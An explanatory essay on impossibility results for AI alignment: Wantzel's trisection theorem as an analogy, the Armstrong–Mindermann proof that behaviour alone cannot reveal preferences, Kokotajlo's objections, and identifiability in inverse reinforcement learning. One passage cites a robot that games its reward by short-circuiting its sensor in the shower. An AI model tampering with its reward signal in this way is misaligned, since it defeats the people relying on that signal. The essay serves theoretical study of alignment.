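# What Impossibility Results for AI Alignment Methods Show About Alignment Itself

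## What an impossibility result states, and how wide it reaches

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the relevant people want or intend. An alignment method is any procedure for building, training or checking a system so that it comes out aligned, such as inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour or proving mathematically that a neural network never gives a certain output. Researchers have proposed many methods and have also found limits. Inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions about how rational the person is. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so no fast procedure is likely to handle every network. Researchers have also found a counterexample to every early proposal for getting a model to report what it knows. Some writers conclude that no method could work, but whether that follows depends on what these results cover.

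An impossibility result is a proof that no procedure of a stated kind meets a stated standard in all the stated cases. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, define an impossibility theorem in much the same way, as a demonstration that nobody can solve a particular problem "as described in the claim". That qualifier is easy to drop. (Their definition of alignment is a different one, though. They call a group of systems aligned when each member gains at least as much from working together as it would if some of them acted in their own interest, so a theorem about alignment in their sense need not concern an AI that does what people want.)

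The historian of mathematics Lützen points out in *The history of mathematical impossibility* (2019) that any impossibility theorem can also be stated in a positive form. "No method in this class works" means the same as "every method in this class fails". A large part of understanding such a result is finding out which methods "every" covers.

### Trisecting an angle

Greek geometers wanted to divide any given angle into three equal parts with a compass and a straightedge (a ruler without marks). The rules allowed them only to draw a line through two points, draw a circle with a given centre and radius, and use the points where lines and circles cross. The philosopher of science Norton explains in *Paradoxes of Impossibility* that a geometer who starts from a segment of length 1 can use these moves only to add, subtract, multiply and divide lengths and to take square roots.

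Trisection needs more. To trisect an angle of 60° is to construct the length t = cos 20°, and t solves the equation

8t³ − 6t − 1 = 0.

Every length that the permitted moves can produce is a root of some polynomial that does not factor and whose degree is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The polynomial above does not factor either, but its degree is 3, so no sequence of permitted moves, however long, yields cos 20°. Pierre Wantzel published the proof in 1837.

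Now call the angle AOB, with its corner at O, and draw a circle around O through A and B. Put two marks on the straightedge, one radius apart. Extend the line AO beyond the far side of the circle. Then slide and turn the straightedge, keeping it against B, until one mark sits on the circle, at a point C, and the other sits on the extended line, at a point D. The angle at D is exactly a third of AOB. CD, CO and OB all have the length of the radius, so the triangles DCO and COB are isosceles. If the angle at D is α, the angle COD is also α, so the exterior angle OCB is 2α, and OBC is also 2α. AOB is an exterior angle of the triangle ODB, so it equals α + 2α = 3α.

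Trisecting an angle by sliding a marked ruler does not contradict Wantzel's theorem, because the theorem covers only particular moves and this is not one of them. According to Lützen (2011), in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom*, amateurs often mistakenly take the theorem to mean that nobody can trisect an angle at all. Norton goes further and calls such a problem ill-defined until someone specifies the tools.

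In *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, the computer scientist Lipton (2009) concludes from examples like this one that anyone who has proved that no X solves a problem should look hard at methods outside X. X may be narrower than anyone noticed. Lipton recalls an early twentieth-century paper (he has lost the citation) with a careful proof that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. Its author had assumed, without saying so, that the rocket's mass stays constant while it burns its fuel.

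Dardashti (2021) describes a better documented example from physics in *No-Go Theorems*. In 1967 Coleman and Mandula proved, from five explicit conditions, that the symmetries of space-time and the internal symmetries of particles can be combined only in a trivial way. Physicists largely gave up on combining them. Within a few years, three groups that weren't trying to get around the theorem did so non-trivially, through what physicists now call supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had assumed that the symmetries are represented by a structure called a Lie algebra, and the three groups used a more general one. An impossibility theorem about alignment also depends on a judgement that the mathematics covers everything people might try, and that judgement can be wrong even if the mathematics is correct.

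### Four claims of increasing strength

People use "alignment method X is impossible" for at least four different claims. A case here means anything the method has to handle, such as a person whose preferences it must learn or a network it must check.

1. This method fails in some case.
2. Every method of class C fails in some case.
3. There is one case in which every method fails.
4. No aligned system of this capability exists.

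One counterexample is enough for the first claim. The second needs an argument that covers the whole class, and it is easy to hear its conclusion, that every method fails somewhere, as the much stronger statement that somewhere every method fails. Logicians mark the difference by the order of two quantifiers, "for every method there is a case" against "there is a case such that for every method". Suppose a class holds just three methods and the problem allows just three cases:

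| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | fails | works | works |
| Method B | works | fails | works |
| Method D | works | works | fails |

Every row contains a failure, so every method in the class fails in some case. No column consists of failures only, so no case defeats them all. Someone who knew which case they faced could simply pick a method that works there. If the methods give yes-or-no answers, one does not even need to know that, because in each column two of the three are right and a majority vote succeeds everywhere. The vote is a fourth method, outside the class. (Had the class been wide enough to include voting, a proof that every method in it fails would have had to find a case that defeats the vote too.)

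Machine learning has a theorem with exactly this structure. A learner sees some inputs with their labels, each 0 or 1, and must predict the labels of other inputs. The no-free-lunch theorem, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David present it in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), covers every learner whose training examples number fewer than half the possible inputs. For each such learner, there is a task on which some rule gets every label right but the learner has at least a 1-in-7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. The learner has seen fewer than half the inputs, and if every labelling of the rest is possible, the labels it has seen carry no information about the others. Whatever it guesses, some labelling makes the guesses bad. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the result so that a computer could check the proof.

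Still, for any task on which one learner fails, another does well. A trivial example is a learner that ignores its data and always outputs the right rule for that task. A more practical solution is to use prior knowledge. Suppose the inputs are numbers and we know that the label switches from 1 to 0 at a single threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, 106 examples are enough.

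The trisection result is stronger in one respect, because no ruler-and-compass construction can trisect a 60° angle, so the whole class fails on a single case. But the class is narrow, and adding two marks to the ruler makes trisection possible. Whether every method in a class fails on the same case is a separate question from how wide the class is, and a result can be strong on one and weak on the other.

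The learner that always outputs the right rule is a cheat, but it affects how to read the list. If "every method" means literally every procedure, then one method is to write out the code of an aligned system, which succeeds whenever such a system exists. Claim 3 is then equivalent to claim 4. The two claims differ only if claim 3 is limited to methods that somebody could choose without already knowing the answer.

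Results like the no-free-lunch theorem are about the worst case, the hardest case the problem's definition allows, however rare. Turing's theorem, that no procedure can decide for every computer program whether it eventually stops, is also a worst-case result. Lipton notes that the question is easy for many real programs. A program whose only loops run a fixed number of times must stop, and a Microsoft project called Terminator had good success at finding out whether programs could hang an operating system. How much the worst case matters depends on where the cases come from. A rare failure stays rare if cases turn up at random, but the worst case is what counts if an attacker is searching for failures, or if a training process in effect searches for them by rewarding whatever gets past a check. Brcic and Yampolskiy accordingly describe safety as a game against an ideal adversary.

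### Existence, construction and knowledge

Someone who asks whether alignment is possible may want to know whether any possible system is aligned, whether people can build one, or whether they can know that they have built one. Lützen sorts mathematical impossibilities in a similar way, by whether the missing thing is an object, a construction or a proof. For example, no length exists that fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. A 20° angle exists but cannot be constructed with ruler and compass. Euclid's parallel postulate cannot be proved from his other axioms.

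An impossibility result can rule out proving that a system is safe without ruling out that a safe system exists. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs for systems of unlimited generality. It then uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any framework strong enough to reason about such a system leaves some true alignment properties unprovable. In these cases the system is safe, but the framework contains no proof of it.

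People also do not have to start from an arbitrary system and then test it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure decides alignment for every model. The paper adds that there is an enumerable set of provably aligned AIs (a program could list them one after another), which people can build from a finite set of operations that already have proofs. Somebody must first supply the function that defines aligned output, and the list may not include any very capable systems. Still, the result shows that the lack of a test that works on every system does not mean nobody could ever know that a system is aligned.

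Whether an aligned system can be built is also a separate question from whether its alignment can be checked. A company could train an aligned system by luck and have no way to tell it from one that behaves well only during tests. And if no aligned system existed at some level of capability, checking systems at that level would be trivial, since a checker that rejected all of them would never be wrong.

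### Impossible and too costly

A task can be impossible because it would take too long, like copying out every book in the Library of Congress by hand, or because no amount of time would be enough, like doubling a cube with ruler and compass. Quanta Magazine's *When Math Gets Impossibly Hard* (2020) distinguishes these two senses, but computer scientists often call both impossibility. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989), which collects over a hundred results about computers that work together, includes proofs that a task cannot be done within a certain resource limit as well as proofs that it cannot be done at all.

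An impossibility result can be closely related to a lower bound on what a task requires. Suppose several processes share a resource that only one of them may use at a time, and they coordinate by reading and writing shared variables. A single variable is not enough, no matter how many values it can hold. This follows from a more general lower bound: n processes need at least n variables.

Checking a neural network with 100 on-off inputs is also limited by computing time rather than logic. The network has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, about 10³⁰. A computer could in principle try each one, but at a billion a second this would take some 40 trillion years. The check is practically impossible unless somebody finds a faster procedure, and the NP-hardness of verification bears on how much faster a procedure can be. Better algorithms and more hardware can reduce computing time, but they can't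 remove a logical barrier, which can be avoided only by changing the terms of the problem.

Engineers often change the terms of a problem. Lynch observed that most systems developers keep trying after they learn that their goal is impossible, and she attributed this to flexible goals rather than obstinacy. A developer who cannot guarantee a result may settle for a high enough probability of it.

### Five questions to ask of any result

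Lynch argues that an impossibility proof needs exact, separate descriptions of the problem and of the permitted solutions. For alignment, it helps to divide these descriptions further.

1. Which methods does the result cover? Wantzel's covers finite sequences of ruler-and-compass moves. A result about alignment might cover every possible training procedure, or only procedures that learn from watching people act.
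2. Which cases? Wantzel ruled out a construction that works for all angles, and many single angles are easy. A right angle is one of them: its third is 30°, the sine of 30° is 1/2, and anyone can halve a segment.
3. What information does the method have? Nobody can construct an angle of π/7 (about 25.7°) from nothing with ruler and compass. But give a geometer an angle of 3π/7 and its third is within reach, because five copies side by side make one full turn plus π/7. The given angle supplies what the tools could not.
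4. What resources? Wantzel's theorem allows any finite number of steps, so it is not about cost. It does need the number to be finite. Bisecting again and again gives a quarter of the angle, a sixteenth, a sixty-fourth and so on, and the infinite sum 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … is exactly 1/3.
5. What standard of success? Stop that sum after five terms and a 60° angle yields 19.98°, an error of about a fiftieth of a degree. Wantzel's theorem forbids only the exact answer. In the same way, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results descended from Gödel and Turing deny 100 per cent guarantees of security, which leaves open whether people could have 99.9 per cent, and whether 99.9 per cent would be enough.

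## The proof that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

One way to align an AI would be to let it work out what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and the system learns by trial and error to collect a high total. This suits chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss −1, but it is much less clear what reward function to write for a robot that scrambles eggs. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described it as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

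IRL works well for some tasks. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, which researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A system could instead imitate people, but imitation won't make it better than they are, and a reward function can guide it in situations nobody has demonstrated.

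People don't always choose optimally. Many methods allow for this by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option but sometimes slip at random, with the probability of each option proportional to e raised to its value. But many human mistakes aren't random. Suppose Ann eats salad every Monday and cake every Friday. She values salad at +1 and cake at −1 on both days, but eats cake on Fridays because her willpower has run out by then. A noisily rational person with these values would choose cake only e⁻¹/(e¹ + e⁻¹) of the time, or about 12 per cent, and the chance of ten cakes on ten Fridays would be less than one in a billion. A method that assumes noisy rationality will therefore infer that Ann prefers cake to salad on Fridays.

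Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot infer anything about a person's reward function from their behaviour without assuming something about how rational they are. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) would not help, but the support for this claim is weaker.

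### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, with values between −1 and 1. The planner p holds all of the person's rationality and bias. Formally, it is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for which action the person takes in each state. If the observed policy is π, the pair is compatible with it when

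p(R) = π.

In other words, someone who wanted R and planned like p would behave exactly as this person does.

The observer knows the person's policy π completely, and also knows how the environment responds to every action. π includes what the person would do in situations that never come up, and a "state" can contain the whole history so far. If answering questions counts as an action, π also includes every answer the person would give. More watching can't help, since the observer can already predict every action perfectly.

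Ann, Ben and Cleo all eat salad on Mondays and cake on Fridays, but for different reasons. On Mondays Ann's planner picks the food she values most, salad, and on Fridays it picks the food she values least, cake. Ben values cake at +1 and salad at −1, but on Mondays he has lunch with health-conscious colleagues and orders what he likes least. On Fridays he eats alone and has what he wants. Cleo is perfectly rational and likes salad on Mondays and cake on Fridays.

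Theorem 1 generalises this. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The planner that returns π for every reward function is one such p, which proves the claim. The theorem also states that any planner that can produce π produces it from some reward function, which is true by definition. So π rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that never output π.

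The planner in the proof describes someone whose desires have no effect on what they do. Dismissing the theorem because there are no such people means making an assumption about planners, and the theorem is about what can be inferred without such assumptions. Ruling out strange planners also wouldn't separate Ann from Ben, since neither of them is strange.

IRL researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some ambiguity about rewards. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which actions are best, but this ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't change what an AI should do either. Sometimes the same actions are best under two reward functions in one environment but not in another, so watching a rational person in several environments can help tell the two apart. This doesn't help if we don't know how rational the person is, because we could treat all the environments as parts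 of one big environment, and Theorem 1 would apply to the person's policy there.

A method that sees only π has to give the same answer for Ann and for Ben, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Every such method therefore fails for somebody, but for any given person some method gives the right answer. One that always answers "salad", for example, is right about Ann. Of the five questions to ask of any result, this one is least restrictive on information and resources, since it allows complete data and unlimited computing time. It still holds under those conditions because it covers only methods that assume nothing about the planner.

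Armstrong and Mindermann see the theorem as an instance of the is-ought gap, the philosopher David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without some further premise. Behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They also put the point in terms of probability. To calculate how likely a policy is if the person wants R, one has to average over the possible planners:

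P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The sum cannot be calculated without P(p), the probability of each planner. The formula seems more useful than the comparison with Hume. What Ann wants is arguably just another fact about her. If so, the gap is between two facts, how she behaves and what she wants, and inferring the second from the first requires an assumption.

### How much an AI can lose

An AI that guesses wrong about R might still do fairly well by the person. The usual measure is regret, the best total anyone could have achieved under the person's true reward function minus the total the AI achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. For any policy q that the AI might follow,

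max over R of Reg(q, R) ≥ ½ · (max over q′ and R of Reg(q′, R)).

Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. Theorem 1 shows that the person's behaviour can't rule out that reward function.

When rewards lie between −1 and 1, the proof compares a reward function R with −R, where R has the largest possible gap between its highest possible total M and its lowest possible total m. If the AI's total under R is V, its regret is M − V. Under −R, the highest possible total is −m and the AI gets −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of that.

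Suppose an AI orders lunch for Ann on Monday and Friday. Her total lies between −2 and 2, so the largest possible regret is 4. If the AI orders salad both days, its regret is 0, but it would be 4 if the customer were Ben. If it tosses a coin each day, the expected total is 0 and the regret is 2 for either of them. No other way of ordering can guarantee less than 2 to both. (This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't mean the AI will do badly by Ann. It means that nothing in her behaviour guarantees that it won't.)

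Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal may be false. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. The robot may suspect that this reading is wrong, but if any error is possible, the reading for baking cakes could just as well be the wrong one, and the shower could be the right place to stand. Everitt and colleagues didn't find their result surprising, since a signal that may be wrong in any way has no connection with the truth. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, saw little new in applying the result to preferences, because the unknown planner plays the same role as the unknown error in the signal. The reviewer thought the paper's real contribution was its argument about simplicity.

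### Why Occam's razor does not settle it

A learner can usually get around no-free-lunch theorems by preferring simple explanations, so the obvious remedy is to pick the simplest pair compatible with π. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They construct three degenerate pairs, which are simple and compatible with π but useless. Two of them use a reward function R_π that gives 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action.

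- The indifferent planner p_π with zero reward. The planner returns π whatever goes in, so this person wants nothing and behaves like Ann anyway.
- The greedy planner p_g with R_π. The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so this person wants to do exactly what they do.
- The anti-greedy planner −p_g with −R_π. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so this person hates everything they do and does it for that reason.

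According to Proposition 7, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. Suppose the shortest program for the simplest pair, (p, R), has a million bits. With an added instruction to feed R into p, the program outputs π. Another short instruction builds p_π or R_π from π, and the zero reward and the greedy planner take hardly any code. If these additions total 200 bits, each degenerate pair has a program of at most 1,000,200 bits. However complicated the person is, the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

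The size of this difference depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which a single 0 stands for Ann's true pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic steps such as applying p to R are short. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, but these steps are short in ordinary languages, where, for example, a short loop can pick the highest-scoring action.

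Proposition 8 compares what the person wants with its opposite. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then plans like p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If the true pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, so is (−p, −R), which is at most a couple of minus signs more complex. Ann and Ben are related in this way. "Most valued on Monday, least valued on Friday" is no longer than "least valued on Monday, most valued on Friday", so simplicity gives us no reason to think that this person wants salad.

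The table shows what an AI would order if it inferred each of these reward functions from Ann's meals and then maximised it.

| Inferred reward | Planner that makes it fit | Monday, Friday | Value to Ann | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (Ann's own) | Ann's own | salad, salad | 2 | 0 |
| R_π | greedy | salad, cake | 0 | 2 |
| −R_π | anti-greedy | cake, salad | 0 | 2 |
| zero | indifferent | anything | −2 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
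| −R (Ben's) | Ben's | cake, cake | −2 | 4 |

With R_π, the AI repeats Ann's lapses and scores 0 when it could have scored 2. With −R, it scores −2, the worst result any policy could give her.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a measure of simplicity that also counts running time, but the indifferent pair still passes, because its planner never looks at its input and so runs about as fast as π itself. The other two degenerate pairs also pass if the planner can read the code of the reward function. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three pairs, but using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest would divide the complexity in any proportion. These arguments don't cover every possible measure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in a note to *Humans can be assigned any values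 whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly carry over to regularization, the techniques machine-learning engineers use to keep models simple, though Shah finds it suggestive.

### The unproved step

Proposition 7 puts an upper limit on the complexity of the degenerate pairs but doesn't establish how complex the sensible pair is, meaning the one that fits human judgements about what is rational. If the sensible pair were the simplest of all, Occam's razor would select it, and the degenerate pairs would do no harm even if they were almost as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the sensible pair to be well above the minimum complexity, which is their Conjecture 9. They argue for it but don't prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and such a definition would probably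 solve the whole problem.

One of their arguments is that biases take a lot of information to describe. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, anyone who has a pair can calculate how far the person falls short of the best policy in each state. This shortfall is the same in every state for the degenerate pairs, but listing it for a sensible pair takes an enormous table.

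A sensible pair also seems to require information that π doesn't contain, because people disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When the psychologists Slovic and Tversky asked people about a puzzle involving gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Choosing a sensible pair therefore means deciding whose judgement to follow, and when. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences.

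The version they first submitted assumed, as a premise of a theorem, that the information about biases is complex even for someone who already has π. The NIPS reviewer called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify. Their explanation persuaded the reviewer to raise the score, but in the final paper the claim is still only a conjecture.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the degenerate pairs are simple but denied that this is a problem. Suppose the shortest way to generate Ann's behaviour is to run her true planner p on her true reward function R. Then the shortest program for π contains p and R. Every degenerate pair contains π, so each one consists of the true pair plus some extra code. In the example above, the true pair would take a million bits and the degenerate pairs slightly more, so a search for the simplest pair would find the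 true one first. Kokotajlo called this supposition the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. He didn't believe it, but he complained that the paper had given no good reason to reject it.

He thought the arguments for Conjecture 9 missed the point. The sensible pair is complex, but so is human behaviour, and the question is whether the pair is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. The pair does contain more information than π, but so does every particular way of generating π, including the shortest. Nor did he think the long and fruitless search supported the conjecture, since physicists haven't finished their search either.

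Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L that act on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π and allows the same trick. One can define a "law" that yields the actual history whatever the initial conditions are. It fits all the data and is hardly more complex than the simplest explanation, but it is useless for working out what would have happened otherwise, such as whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if somebody had posted the launch codes on the internet. If the argument shows that Occam's razor fails for preferences, it should show the same for physics, which most philosophers of science would not accept.

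In the comments, Armstrong agreed that the simplicity of the degenerate pairs has much stronger formal support than the complexity of the sensible one, but he thought the table of biases was enough to establish that complexity. A compressed file that unpacks to a picture plus an intricate extra one has to be bigger than a file that unpacks to the first picture alone, unless the extra picture somehow follows from the first. In the same way, the sensible pair has to be more complex than π, because it yields both π and the table.

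Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question. If his hypothesis is true, the shortest program for π already contains p and R, and adding the table makes it only slightly longer. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to get the table from the behaviour, but said that somebody would have to support that claim, and that the failure to find such a way so far is evidence against it.

The failure of philosophers and economists to find Ann's preferences is weak evidence against Kokotajlo's hypothesis, because a short program can take a very long time to run. If the hypothesis is true, a short program could find her preferences by running every program of the right length until one reproduces her behaviour, and then reading p and R out of it. If that length is a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 programs to try, so philosophers and economists would have failed this way whether or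 not the method works.

The comparison with physics is harder to judge. Armstrong argued that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything and would have nothing left to do, whereas an observer who predicts Ann perfectly still doesn't know what to order for her. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which they can't learn just by predicting actual events. This reply seems right for the indifferent planner but fails for the negated pair. Flipping the sign of the initial conditions and letting the laws flip it back gives the same physics in an odd notation, but flipping the sign of Ann's reward function changes what the AI does for her, and it orders cake twice.

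Kokotajlo also replied that similar complexity is not equal complexity. Every good theory has slightly longer variants with a pointless complication added, and Occam's razor normally rules them out. How much this helps depends on the number of extra bits. Under the usual simplicity prior, each bit halves the probability of an explanation, so a negated pair that was ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less likely. The difference is roughly zero for Ann and Ben, and would be a few bits for a real person. The exact number would depend on the programming language, and no observation could correct a bad choice of language, since both pairs fit everything the person might do.

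Theorem 1 and the regret bound still hold, and Propositions 7 and 8 hold given a reasonable language. Conjecture 9 may well be true, but the paper's arguments don't establish it, and without it the claim in the paper's title is not proved.

### Whether there is a true pair to find

Kokotajlo himself gave the best reason to doubt the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which is that the brain probably doesn't have separate parts for wanting and planning. Once we have a good theory of the brain, the shortest description of how someone behaves will probably have many components, and people will argue about which of them an AI should serve and which it should correct for. Another commenter would be astonished if a reward function in people's heads turned out to drive their behaviour.

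But if there is no such part, it is unclear what would make any pair the true one. Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a person's preferences are an interpretation we put on them, not a fact about them. Humans share evolved machinery for empathy, so they tend to interpret each other in the same way, and the interpretation feels like a fact. An AI without this machinery could predict us perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view it would not be wrong.

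A commenter called Veedrac objected that preferring a happy life to a life of agony is an objective fact about a person. We could use a temperature scale that gives hotter things lower numbers, but that wouldn't make heat subjective. Veedrac may be right that there are objective facts about what a person feels, but Theorem 1 would still hold, because it only covers what follows from the person's behaviour.

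Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cite the result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* as showing that it is impossible to infer preferences "from our behavior alone". Theorem 1 proves this if "alone" means without any assumption about how people plan, so it is no objection to methods that make such assumptions. In the comments on Armstrong's informal version, a critic pointed out that someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen will make a sandwich and not stab themselves, which seems enough to reject −R. Armstrong said that he wanted to make IRL work, not throw it out, and agreed that a few obvious assumptions exclude all the degenerate pairs. But he thought that a great many pairs almost as bad would remain, and that excluding them all would in effect mean writing the right reward function by hand.

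## What extra assumptions and evidence make preferences learnable

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about preferences, not alignment. To conclude from it that alignment is impossible, one needs three more premises:

1. An aligned AI has to learn people's preferences.
2. It can learn them only from behaviour.
3. It may not assume anything about how rational people are.

Even if all three premises hold, the theorem shows only that every method fails for at least one person. But nobody could rely on a method that just happens to be right about one person, so the premises are worth testing. The premise that bans assumptions is the easiest to reject.

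### Assuming something about rationality

Suppose the person who eats salad on Mondays and cake on Fridays chooses salad for both days when ordering a week ahead. If we assume that choices made in advance are a better guide to what people value than choices made at the counter, then this person is Ann, whose willpower has run out by Friday, and not Ben, who loves cake. Observation can't establish this assumption, because Ben's planner can also explain the advance orders (perhaps his colleagues see the order form). An assumption about what counts as rational or valuable is called a normative assumption. Such an assumption may still be true, and most people would accept this one for lunch choices.

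Economists routinely assume that people choose rationally. Rawat and Rust describe a model that uses this assumption to infer what Danish car buyers want. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data can't show what a tax cut would do, but a model of buyers' preferences can predict it. According to the model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

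Even the strong assumption that a person is perfectly rational lets an observer learn little about their preferences. The observer can infer which action is best in each state but not by how much, and can't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, since that would make every action equally good. Assuming the person is noisily rational lets the observer learn much more, because how often the person chooses the worse option shows how much better the other one is.

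Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a noisily rational person. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) the probability that this leads to state s′. The discount factor γ is how much a point tomorrow counts today, and λ is the amount of noise. If the observer knows all of these, the reward functions that fit are

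R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and v can give each state any number at all. With n states and k actions, R has nk unknown values. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

For example, suppose Dee runs on 90 per cent of mornings. Running makes her fit the next day and resting makes her unfit. Take γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. She might enjoy running ln 9 ≈ 2.2 points more than resting and not care about being fit. Or she might be indifferent to running but value each fit day at 2.4 points, discounted to about 2.2 the day before. She might even hate running and value fitness still more. Her behaviour fits all three explanations equally well, but if a pill could keep her fit whatever she did, whether she should still run would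 depend on which one is true.

The pill also offers a way to find out. If Dee takes it and still runs on 90 per cent of mornings, she enjoys running. If she now runs on only half of them, she was doing it for her fitness. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough in general if they differ sufficiently. The observer then knows the reward function up to a constant, which makes no difference to any choice. To state the condition, write T̃ and γ̃ for the second environment. Whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

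w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. In other words, no change to the reward function, apart from adding a constant, goes unnoticed in both environments.

A second person with the same reward function but less patience can replace a second environment. With γ = 0.5, someone who runs only to be fit would run on 77 per cent of mornings, while someone who enjoys it would still run on 90 per cent. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two or three such people are enough. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a few to learn a perfectly rational agent's rewards, except for their scale.

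Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the person's policy can cause large errors in the reward function. The second environment also helps only because the observer assumes that Dee is noisily rational in both.

### How wrong the assumption can be

Real people aren't noisily rational, so it matters how far they can depart from the assumed planner before the inference fails. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) answers this for three common planners and two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to identify the best policies correctly, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies correctly. Two of the planners are versions of noisy rationality that differ in whether the person's plans allow for the randomness of their own later choices.

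| Assumed planner | Finds the best policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | the assumption is exactly right | never, apart from trivial cases |
| Noisily rational, ignoring later noise | the person takes the best action most often | at most the amount of noise is wrong |
| Noisily rational, allowing for later noise | no simple condition | at most the amount of noise is wrong |

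If someone picks the best of four lunches 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent, a method that assumes noisy rationality can still identify the best lunch for them, whatever causes their mistakes. The method fails for Ann because she takes the worse option every Friday.

All three planners also need the right discount factor and a correct account of how actions change the world. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a slight error in either can do more than slight harm, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

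Dee's case shows how this can happen. Suppose her discount factor is 0.9 but the method assumes 0.89. One reward function that then fits her behaviour gives her 2.2 points for enjoying a run, a bonus of 890 for running, and a penalty of 1,000 on every day that she starts fit. At 0.89, a penalty of 1,000 tomorrow counts as 890 today, so it cancels the bonus. At her real discount factor, the penalty counts as 900, which makes running about 8 points worse than resting, so an AI that planned for her with this reward function would have her rest.

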